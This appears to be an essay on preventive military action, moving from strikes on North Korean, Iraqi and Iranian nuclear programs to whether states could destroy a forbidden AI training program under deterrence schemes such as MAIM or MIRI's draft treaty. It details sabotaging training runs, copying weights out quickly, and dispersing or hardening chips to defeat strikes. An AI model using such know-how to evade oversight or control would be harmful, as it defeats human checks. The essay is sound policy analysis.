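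The risk of retaliation was the other obstacle to a strike on North Korea. Cho Myung Chul, a North Korean defector who had attended high-level military meetings, estimated that a limited strike had about an 80% chance of leading to general war. He said that North Korea's leaders had studied the Gulf War and concluded that Iraq had been too passive. General Gary Luck, who commanded the American and South Korean forces, also feared escalation. According to a 1995 estimate, such a war could kill up to 100,000 Americans and cost up to $100 billion.

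Multiplying 80% by 100,000 gives an expected loss of up to 80,000 American lives. If a strike had an even chance of ending the program, the United States would have to value ending it at more than 160,000 American lives to meet the willingness condition. These numbers are rough, since 80% was one defector's guess and 100,000 was an upper limit. They also leave out Korean deaths, which would probably have been most of the total.

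South Korea had seriously considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991. By 1994 an American attack would probably have needed South Korea's cooperation, which gave the country most exposed to retaliation some say in the decision. Kuwait and Qatar had much less say over the 2026 war. Retaliation could also have killed far more people in Seoul than Iran could threaten to kill in the Gulf, and Washington treated those possible deaths as a reason not to attack.

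No government that weighed the consequences of striking North Korea wanted to do it. Governments were not waiting for one another to go first, as they would be in a volunteer's dilemma. The United States instead negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea promised to keep its NPT obligations and readmit inspectors in return for energy and economic aid.

The deal broke down in 2002, when North Korea seemed to admit to a secret enrichment plant. The United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and withdrew from the treaty. Defenders of the deal argue that North Korea had only one or two weapons in 2002 instead of the hundred or so it could otherwise have made. The hundred is a guess, since the program might have met other obstacles. Still, the deal froze plutonium production for eight years without killing anyone,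 which compares well with the delays claimed for the Osirak strike.

Perry's willingness to fight arguably helped produce the deal, but the threat did not hold North Korea to its promises, and nobody carried it out when the deal collapsed. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no state ever struck the country, even though it was the clearest treaty violator in the table.

### Bombing a state that isn't arming

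In March 2003, two months after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States invaded Iraq, even though North Korea had a nuclear weapons program and Iraq didn't. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) argues that the United States had more to gain and less to lose by attacking Iraq. North Korea could devastate Seoul, while Iraq had lost badly in 1991 and looked easy to defeat. The paper adds that a North Korean bomb would change little for the United States, which already had few good military options against North Korea, while an Iraqi bomb would have protected Saddam Hussein from attack.

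The invasion still depended on a belief that Iraq might be arming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) explains how a government can rationally attack without conclusive evidence. A weapons program takes years to produce a weapon. If rivals can see the program clearly, they can threaten to attack before it is finished, which makes starting it pointless. But a state may be tempted to build in secret if it can present its rivals with a finished bomb. Because the rivals know this, they aren't reassured when they see no sign of a program.

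A stripped-down version shows how often such an attack would hit the wrong state. Let D be the harm a watching state would suffer from a secret bomb, and c the cost of a preventive war that is sure to succeed. Without evidence either way, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of secret arming exceeds c/D. If the watcher never attacked without evidence, the other state would arm. If it always did, the other state would gain nothing by arming, and the watcher would have no reason to attack. Neither pattern can last, so in equilibrium both sides stay unpredictable and the chance of secret arming settles at exactly c/D. Therefore

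share of attacks without evidence that hit a state with no program = 1 − c/D

If a war would do the watcher 60 units of harm and the bomb would do 100, 40% of these attacks are mistakes, and the share rises to 80% if the war would do only 20. The threat of an easy war deters most states from arming, so more of the states still under suspicion are innocent, and the watcher has to keep attacking some of them to maintain the threat. A single government makes this error even though it judges the odds accurately, whereas in the unilateralist's curse the most mistaken of several governments acts.

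The argument also implies that when inspectors are almost certain to catch a secret program, a state gains nothing by arming and no preventive war is needed. Iraq had ended its nuclear program after 1991, under inspections and sanctions. Inspectors returned in late 2002 after nearly four years away, but their results were ambiguous and the United States was demanding proof beyond doubt. Debs and Monteiro think the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American leaders unwilling to tolerate even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb. Saddam may have kept up the ambiguity to impress Iran, Israel and his own people.

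David Lake, the political scientist whose account Debs and Monteiro were disputing, thinks their explanation gives the American government too much credit. He argues that it deceived itself, ignored evidence that the Iraqi programs had ended and did not try hard enough to learn what the war would cost. If he is right, a more careful government could have avoided the mistake. Both explanations may be partly right, since uncertainty about Iraq made wishful thinking easier. For a treaty that depends on willing states, Lake's account is somewhat more comforting, because better procedures can reduce self-deception, while only better inspection can reduce the errors that Debs and Monteiro describe.

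### What other governments may conclude

A strike also affects states other than the one attacked. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a credible threat of attack deters programs that others can see. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programs soon after the invasion of Iraq. The invasion may have contributed to that decision, although Reiter attributes it largely to broader international pressure. Deterred programs are the hardest to count because a government that decides against a bomb may leave no record of having wanted one.

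There is more evidence of states hiding their programs. After the 1981 raid on Osirak, Iraq built in secret, and Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter both link the scale of that work to the raid. Reiter cites a 2005 report that North Korea had sent advisers to help Iran build underground bunkers for its nuclear work. Dolzikova suggests that states could protect their civilian nuclear plants by spreading them out, so that a single strike achieves less. A state hiding a weapons program can do the same, and each new site makes the next strike less likely to succeed.

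Fear of attack can also make a government speed up its weapons program. In a comparison across countries, Sobek, Foster and Robison found that nuclear weapons programs are linked with the outbreak of armed conflict. Their explanation is that rivals want to settle disputes before the program is complete. A state with an unfinished program can escape this danger by stopping or by finishing quickly. Reiter proposes making stopping more attractive by promising not to invade in exchange for real concessions, since a government that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give up its best protection.

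Early analyses of the June 2025 strikes mostly concern whether Iran will choose to build a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* warned that Iran might want a bomb more than before, to deter further attacks. Another of its articles, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, noted that the strikes had started a debate in Iran about the value of the NPT. The Washington Institute's *After the Bombing* also said that Iran's incentive might have grown, but added that the damage could make a bomb harder to build and give the United States more leverage.

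By May 2026 there was some evidence for the second view. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) summarised an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that the two wars had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn enriched uranium into a weapon, partly by killing the people who knew how. Debs and Monteiro predicted in 2013 that Iran's program would survive a limited strike and might intensify, but without inspectors, nobody can yet say whether they were right.

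The United States and its allies attacked Iraq and Iran, neither of which had a nuclear weapon, and never attacked North Korea, which does. But North Korea had at most one or two weapons when it escaped attack in 1994, and it was protected by artillery within range of Seoul. Few governments that might want a bomb have comparable protection during the years it takes to build one, so the obvious lesson, that they should get a bomb, is less useful to them than it seems. Those that try anyway have every reason to keep the work secret, so it may be a long time before anyone knows what they learned from Iran.

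## Could one state destroy a forbidden AI program?

A treaty limiting advanced AI would probably forbid training models above some level of ability, so the typical violator would be a government or company that trained one anyway. A frontier AI program, meaning one that builds the most capable models of its time, needs specialized chips, data centers to house and cool them, a lot of electricity, skilled staff, and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns). A training run takes months of calculation and produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

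An AI program's chips, buildings and power supply are physical targets, as Osirak and Natanz were, while its algorithms and weights are information. A bomb design is also information, but it is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Model weights are the finished product, and whoever holds them needs only chips to run them.

### Buildings and files

| Part of the program | Can an outsider find it? | Can a strike destroy it? | Can its owner copy it? | How fast can its owner replace it? |
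|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Usually | Yes, in one raid | No | Years, if ever |
| Enrichment plant | Sometimes; it can be underground | Yes, unless it is very deep | No | Months for a few centrifuges, years for a plant |
| Data center and power supply | Yes, if large | Yes, unless underground | No | A year or more |
| Chips | Yes, while they sit in a large data center | Yes, with the building | No | Quickly if someone will sell them, otherwise years |
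| Staff | Often | Only by killing people | No, but they can teach others | Years for the most experienced |
| Algorithms | Only by spying | No | Yes | No need, if one copy or one expert survives |
| Model weights | Only by spying | Only if every copy is in reach | Yes, within minutes or hours | Another training run, if every copy is lost |

Large data centers are hard to hide, according to an American computing professor quoted in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purporting to show the site of Stargate UAE, a data center under construction in Abu Dhabi that will draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the location was not public but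 that two people familiar with the matter confirmed it.

It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. The same machines can train a forbidden model, train a permitted one or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same in satellite images each time. American analysts had doubts about the purpose of Al Kibar even though a secret plutonium reactor has few innocent uses, compared with thousands for a data center.

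The weights are the hardest part of an AI program to reach. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in about 27 minutes. Iran's enriched uranium would fill a few trucks, and Iran can't copy it. An AI program can keep ten copies of its weights in ten places, and destroying nine of them would achieve almost nothing. But each copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights, so a program whose leaders worry more about spies than about bombs may keep very few.

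How fast a program can replace lost chips depends on who will sell to it. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, and buyers already compete for the supply. In July 2026 the United States allowed American companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Emirati AI firm G42, to obtain advanced chips without export licences. It could presumably withdraw that permission, and a violator cut off this way would be in much the same position as Syria after it lost North Korea's help. Even a rich state with willing suppliers would be slow to replace buildings. Work on Stargate UAE began in 2025, and its developer expected to open the first fifth of it in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

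### How much time would a strike buy?

Suppose a training run takes six months on all of a program's chips, and an attack on the first day destroys 60% of them. The other 40% can do the same work in 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 months, so the attack causes a delay of nine months. If T is the length of the undisturbed run and f the share of computing power destroyed, the run takes

T / (1 − f)

The delay grows steeply with f. Destroying 20% of the chips delays this run by a month and a half, and destroying 80% delays it by two years. The attacker therefore gains most from destroying the last few sites, which are likely to be the hardest to find.

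An attack late in the run has a less predictable effect. Engineers regularly save the half-trained model in files called checkpoints so that a fault doesn't wipe out the whole run. Suppose the attack comes after five months. If a recent checkpoint survives elsewhere, the remaining 40% of the chips finish the last month's work in two and a half months, a delay of a month and a half. If every checkpoint is destroyed, the program has to start again on those chips and finishes 14 months late. The attacker can't easily find out beforehand whether a checkpoint would survive.

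Even after a first-day attack, the program can shorten the delay.

| What the program does after losing 60% of its chips | Run finishes after | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the rest | 15 months | 9 months |
| Replaces the lost chips after four months | 8.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Already has a method that needs half the computing | 7.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Waits five months for such a method, then starts | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

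The delay depends most on how quickly the program can replace its lost chips. Until the new chips arrive, the program works at 40% of its normal speed, so if they arrive after r months, the delay is 0.6 × r months, up to the maximum of nine. Rebuilding a destroyed data center could easily take longer than the 15 months the run would need at that reduced speed, but a program with spare space elsewhere needs only the chips.

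Better algorithms reduce the computing that a given result requires. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. If a program waits s months before starting, and the requirement halves every h months, it finishes after

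s + 15 × 2^(−s/h)

With h at eight months, the program finishes soonest if it waits about three months, which brings the finish forward from 15 months to 14.6. At the fast end of the range, it should wait about five months and finishes after 12.5 months. At the slow end, waiting never brings the finish forward. So progress in algorithms does little to help the interrupted run finish sooner, unless the program already had a better method.

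Over several years, though, algorithmic progress could help a violator hide. If the number of chips needed to train a model kept halving every eight months, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 4,400 in three years. Across the full range of estimated halving times, it would need between 700 and 17,000. A few thousand chips fit in an ordinary-looking building. These figures may overstate the danger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured gain comes from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If so, a small hidden site would benefit less than the average suggests.

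Once the training run is finished and the weights have been copied elsewhere, destroying the data center causes no delay. The attack would still reduce how many copies of the model its owner could run at once, which might matter a great deal if the owner wanted millions of them for research or war. But a single copy of a large model can usually run on a server or two, and a treaty meant to prevent the model from being built would already have failed.

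Iran's 60% enriched uranium posed a similar problem in June 2025, because Iran had already done most of the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade. But uranium, unlike a trained AI model, can't be copied to other sites, and a strike can bury it under rubble.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. It groups its data centers into regions, each divided into at least three "availability zones" with separate power and cooling, so that a region can survive the loss of a zone. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another struck close to one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone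 strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

AWS's updates, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Two of the UAE region's three zones were badly impaired, more than the region was designed to withstand. Several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. The disruption stayed within the region, unlike some earlier AWS software faults that caused outages around the world.

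Amazon kept lengthening its recovery estimates. On 2 March it expected the Bahrain site to need "many hours", and a few hours later at least a day. By the next morning it warned of a "prolonged" recovery, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. At the end of April it expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) adds that 37 services there were still disrupted and that Amazon had suspended billing.

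Bensinger (2026) reports in *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity* that drone activity disrupted the region again in March. In April a second zone failed, which took the whole region offline. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but BTW Media noted that neither Amazon nor either government had confirmed this. The Swiss security site DCOD, summarising Ars Technica in *Amazon a définitivement perdu des données après des frappes de l'Iran* (2026), says that satellite images confirmed a missile strike, but dates it to 24 July.

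On 15 September Amazon gave up on restoring data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Amazon plans to invest $220 billion this year, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). DCOD puts Amazon's credits to customers at $150 million, less than 0.1% of that investment.

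Most customers lost much less than Amazon did. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of those using the UAE region had resumed work elsewhere, from backups or from data they could still reach. Cheap drones disabled buildings for more than six months, but destroyed only the information that had not been copied elsewhere. An AI program could preserve its weights through such an attack just by keeping copies at other sites, as a careful bank does with its records.

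The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware replied that sensitive government work runs only in the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. If he is right, the attack largely missed Amazon's military work. A state trying to stop one particular training run could likewise hit a company's data centers and miss the one doing the training.

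Gulf governments and companies responded by protecting their data centers better, and kept building. The UAE had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres. Reuters' sources say it will now probably spread most of the project across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 told Reuters only that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

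EnterpriseAM reported that, as of late October, major AI projects in the Gulf worth more than $100 billion had continued without broad stoppages, although insurance had become much more expensive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who had opposed building data centers in the Gulf even before the war, told the publication that they are "soft targets" and that protecting them is expensive enough to make the business case doubtful. A government that wanted a forbidden model for its own security would care less about profit, so these costs would deter it less than they deter Amazon.

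These attacks are poor evidence about a hardened training site. Amazon had protected its buildings with fences, guards and cameras, which don't stop drones. A state expecting an attack could put its chips under rock, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Fordow, and surround them with interceptors. However, Amazon's kind of redundancy would not protect a training run that uses all of a program's chips. A cloud company can move a bank's records to Europe in days, while the program would need to find other chips before it could continue the run. An attack that only inconvenienced most of Amazon's customers might therefore stop a training run for months, if the attacker could reach the chips.

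### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for stopping an AI program by force is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The plan comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means a system that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. A state that had one while its rivals did not might be able to dominate them, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. The three expect rivals to use force before either happens.

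They describe a series of escalating steps. A state begins by spying on the rival's project. It may then sabotage the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse than its makers expected. The next step is open cyberattacks, and the last is physical attacks on data centers and their power supply. If every state expects any bid for superintelligence to end this way, none has much reason to make one. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

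Covert sabotage has a nuclear precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. Around 2010 it wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, which Iran replaced fairly quickly. Ruining a six-month AI training run could cause a longer delay. If nobody noticed the fault until the end, the program would lose all six months, as much time as it would lose if bombing destroyed half its chips on the first day. But engineers who blame a failed run on their own mistake will try again, so sabotage that stays secret can delay a program without deterring it.

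*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks the deterrence argument into three claims, starting with what China would expect if a rival built superintelligence alone. Whether a state could carry out a threat to destroy a rival's AI program is a separate question from whether it would. Critics have raised several practical doubts.

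Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. An AI project has no equivalent, because its models improve gradually and a rival has to judge from outside whether the latest training run goes too far. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, compares mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with the usual conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. It concludes that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet them.

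Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to learn a good deal, since a frontier project employs many people and AI companies guard their secrets badly. They also propose inspections in which AI systems would check a rival's project and report only whether it kept to the agreed limits. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states would be inclined to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that stabilizing measures could put this inclination to better use. That is a reasonable defence of managing the threat, but it doesn't help a government know when to act. A treaty might, because it could set a limit on training in advance and give inspectors the right to check it, which would make inspection at least as important as the ability to strike.

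Timing an attack is difficult even if the red line is clear. In Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programs, the watching state usually waits until a weapon seems close. A finished AI system could be moved out of the building within half an hour of its completion, so a state that waits for certainty may strike too late. If it attacks much earlier, it will be bombing what looks like an ordinary company's data center. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals can make threats long before a project is ready, and can also threaten other things the violator values. Early threats give the violator time to stop, but they also move the policy closer to prevention, as in Begin's attack on Osirak, where it was similarly difficult to show that the danger was real.

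A violator can also disperse its chips. Companies have already trained models across several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, although distance makes it harder for the chips to exchange results constantly, as they must. Suppose a program divides its chips equally among ten sites, and a striker finds five of them and destroys four. The strike removes 40% of the computing power and delays a six-month run by four months. If all the chips had been in one known building, a single successful raid would have ended the run.

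Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang discuss hardening in more detail than dispersal. They estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, costs far more and makes it hard to install new chips later. A rival could sabotage the site during construction, and rock doesn't protect against hackers or disloyal staff. The estimate is plausible for the largest sites, which give off a great deal of heat, but it is less reassuring if better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a violator needs. The UAE's revised plans also suggest that a government worried about missiles may accept much of this trouble, even without a forbidden program to protect.

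*Superintelligence Strategy* presents physical attack as a last resort that will probably be unnecessary, because sabotage and cyberattacks should be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that prefers cooperation and deterrence to a race, acknowledges this but doubts it would last. AI may improve surveillance and computer security, so the best-defended projects might become nearly immune to hacking and sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on threats to attack those projects with bombs or missiles, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

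Under the proposal, rivals would agree beforehand on what each step of the escalation ladder means and would build large data centers away from cities. Both measures would reduce the number of deaths from a single strike. They would do less to limit the escalation that could follow, since a frontier program may well belong to a state with nuclear weapons, and no government has ever bombed a nuclear-armed state's weapons program to stop it. A deniable cyberattack is easier to imagine, but its effects are also easier to repair.

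## Would enforcing an AI treaty fall to one willing state?

No treaty in force limits the training of frontier AI models. The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But researchers have proposed treaties, and at least one proposal specifies when a member could attack a violator.

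Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for something similar in Time magazine in March 2023. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike, even in a country outside the agreement and at some risk of nuclear war. Critics accused him of inviting a catastrophe to prevent a speculative one. Yudkowsky replied that he meant force used by states to uphold an agreement and that he opposed violence by individuals. His reply did not settle whether any particular government would order a strike.

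### What the draft agreement would allow

Two and a half years later, four researchers at MIRI turned the general idea into a legal text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. According to MIRI's *Summary*, companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, so the limit is well below what the industry already uses.

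Members would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would have to run at full speed for two years to reach the banned total.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide whether a member had broken the agreement. A member accused by another would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

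Article XII also lets any member act without the Council's recommendation. The member needs credible evidence that a state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Unless time is short, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the program with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the operation afterwards.

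Article I requires less of the other members, who need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders. A government can comply by not interfering, so the treaty permits second-order free riding. Scher and colleagues say the threat of force is central to the agreement. They argue that similar treaties leave this implicit, and that stating it clarifies the incentives and lets the text limit the use of force.

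The Council can act only when its members agree. China or the United States could therefore block a finding against itself, as permanent members do at the UN. Either could presumably prevent the Council from ruling that its own strike was unjustified. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

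American analysts of Al Kibar could identify the reactor but could not prove what it was for. The draft deals better with this problem because it presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser has to prove only the size of the training run. But none of the draft's twenty definitions covers "credible evidence", so it does not specify how strong that proof must be.

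A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It can still be attacked if it later resumes forbidden work. North Korea, by contrast, kept its reactor and spent fuel when it left the NPT.

Article XII describes its strikes as pre-emptive self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Most would be preventive by the definitions used here, since a training run is not an armed attack, and they would fail the Caroline test for the same reason the Osirak strike did. Members can promise one another not to object to these strikes, but they can't give up the rights of a state that never joined.

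### Managing the states outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement would therefore have to cover states that hadn't signed it.

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, especially if members get security and access to AI computing for permitted uses. The coalition would restrain governments that don't join by controlling the supply of chips. As MIRI explains, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Scher and colleagues conclude that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring other developers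 in or suppress their work enough to remove the threat.

The argument is persuasive for the largest training runs and weaker for small ones. About a thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed could exceed the draft's limit in a month. At 2025 prices they would cost around $31 million, which a smuggler could raise. But a state that had just broken the limit would still be far from the frontier. It would need ten thousand chips to reach 10^25 operations in a month, and a hundred thousand to reach 10^26. The low limit gives the coalition time to notice a violator before its models become the most capable in the world.

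That margin shrinks as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and track. Most of those researchers work openly today, but a government that hid them in a military laboratory would be much harder to check. The coalition would also have to find the chips already in private hands, because a ban on new sales would not cover them.

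### Three possible violators

The willingness condition applies to AI programs as it does to reactors, and the cost of a strike depends very heavily on the target.

| Violator | Plausible striker | What the striker risks | What it could try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak state outside the treaty | The United States or China | Civilian deaths, some condemnation, retaliation against nearby allies | Cutting off chips |
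| A state that a nuclear power protects | A rival of the protector | War with the protector | Pressure from the protector |
| The United States or China | The other one | Nuclear war | Bargaining, secret sabotage |

A weak state is the easiest target of the three. A country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies would have to buy or smuggle its chips, and a data center large enough to matter would be hard to hide. With Washington and Beijing on the same side, neither would veto action at the UN. If the downsides of carrying out a strike were a tenth as large as the benefits for each of them, the volunteer's dilemma formula gives only a 1% chance that neither would strike.

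When a war would be easy, a government is more likely to attack a state that has no program. In the simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's theory, such mistakes become more common as the attacker's expected losses shrink relative to the harm the war would prevent. If those losses are a tenth of that harm, nine out of ten attacks made without evidence would hit an innocent state. A poor country that keeps inspectors out because it distrusts both superpowers could easily be one of them. A weak state may still be able to hurt its neighbours, as Iran did when it closed the Strait of Hormuz.

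If another state protects the violator, much depends on whether the protector belongs to the coalition. A protector in the coalition may not need to strike, because it can threaten to withdraw its troops or cut off chip supplies. In Paul's survey of nuclear sanctions, the two clear successes were South Korea and Taiwan, both of which relied on American protection. An American ally that started a forbidden training run today could face the same pressure.

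A protector outside the coalition can make a strike too risky. Suppose Russia stayed out and protected a client's AI program, and the United States considered bombing it. Say destroying the program is worth 100 to the United States, the raid has a 60% chance of success, and American losses from the raid are 20 if Russia does nothing. The expected gain is 40. If the United States would lose 2,000 in a war with Russia, a 2% chance that the raid starts one wipes out the gain. Russia could therefore deter the raid without promising to fight for its client, as long as the United States thought it might.

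If China or the United States violated the treaty, the plausible striker would be the other. Neither needs the other's permission to keep a program running, and the draft treaty leaves existing chips in place under monitoring, so a government could begin a forbidden training run soon after expelling the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They note that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they judged that countries would be harder to persuade to accept such a treaty.

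They also write that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Taking them at their word gives a simple test. Let x be the chance that the forbidden program would end in a disaster of that size, p the chance that a strike would prevent it, and q the chance that the strike itself would start a nuclear war. If smaller costs are left out, a strike is worthwhile when

p × x > q

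Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. With x at 10% and p at 40%, a government should strike only if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below 4%. A government that puts x at 1% would need to be sure that the risk is below 0.4%, and no general could honestly promise that. With x at 10%, someone who thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war would accept a risk of up to 40%. Yudkowsky's 2023 position makes sense on assumptions like these, but few governments share them.

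*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Officials with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the paper says leaders might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this is most likely if the rival's systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. By then, a strike might come too late to prevent the systems from being copied.

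### Would anyone want to strike?

Israel had much more to lose from an Iraqi or Syrian bomb than other countries did. A misaligned superintelligence, which pursues goals its makers never intended, would threaten every country, so several governments might gain enough from a strike to act alone. The earlier formula gave a 46% chance that none of ten states acts when a state that strikes loses half as much as it gains. If it loses only a hundredth as much, the chance falls to 0.6%. Some state would readily enforce a treaty against a danger of that kind, and the greater concern would be a state striking because it misjudged the threat.

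This assumes that governments believe in the danger. If they doubt it, they will expect less benefit from a strike. They can also easily leave a shared danger to someone else when none of them feels particularly threatened. Begin spoke of a second Holocaust, and leaders have no obvious equivalent to invoke against a training run in another country.

The striker may also want the technology for itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspect a secret project may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence first. A government that discovers a rival's advanced model also has good reason to steal it, which was not an option with Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal China's model if China is first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which CNAS defines as AI that matches human performance on a wide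 variety of tasks.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) offers a framework for judging when AI might lead to such attacks. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), which discusses the version published by the think tank RAND, quotes the framework's four variables: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The second and third correspond to p and c in the willingness condition. The first and fourth help determine b, because a government fears a rival's growing power more when it expects to fight that rival.

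Under this framework, pressure to attack is strongest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that has fallen behind can hope to catch up and has less reason for war. Clark infers that much depends on whether leaders come to believe the more dramatic forecasts. Exercises that RAND ran with participants playing American officials offer some support for this. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

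Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They find an attack more likely when a state already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than when a state is trying to stop a rival from getting it. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

Their first conclusion favors peace but weakens a treaty that needs some state to strike. The second is worse for such a treaty, because the state most tempted to use force could be the violator, which might attack other members' data centers to stop them from copying its forbidden system. However, the framework was designed for a race without a treaty. The odds might differ under an agreement like MIRI's, because a clear limit on training could make a violation easier to recognise and a promise of no reprisals could make a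 strike less risky.
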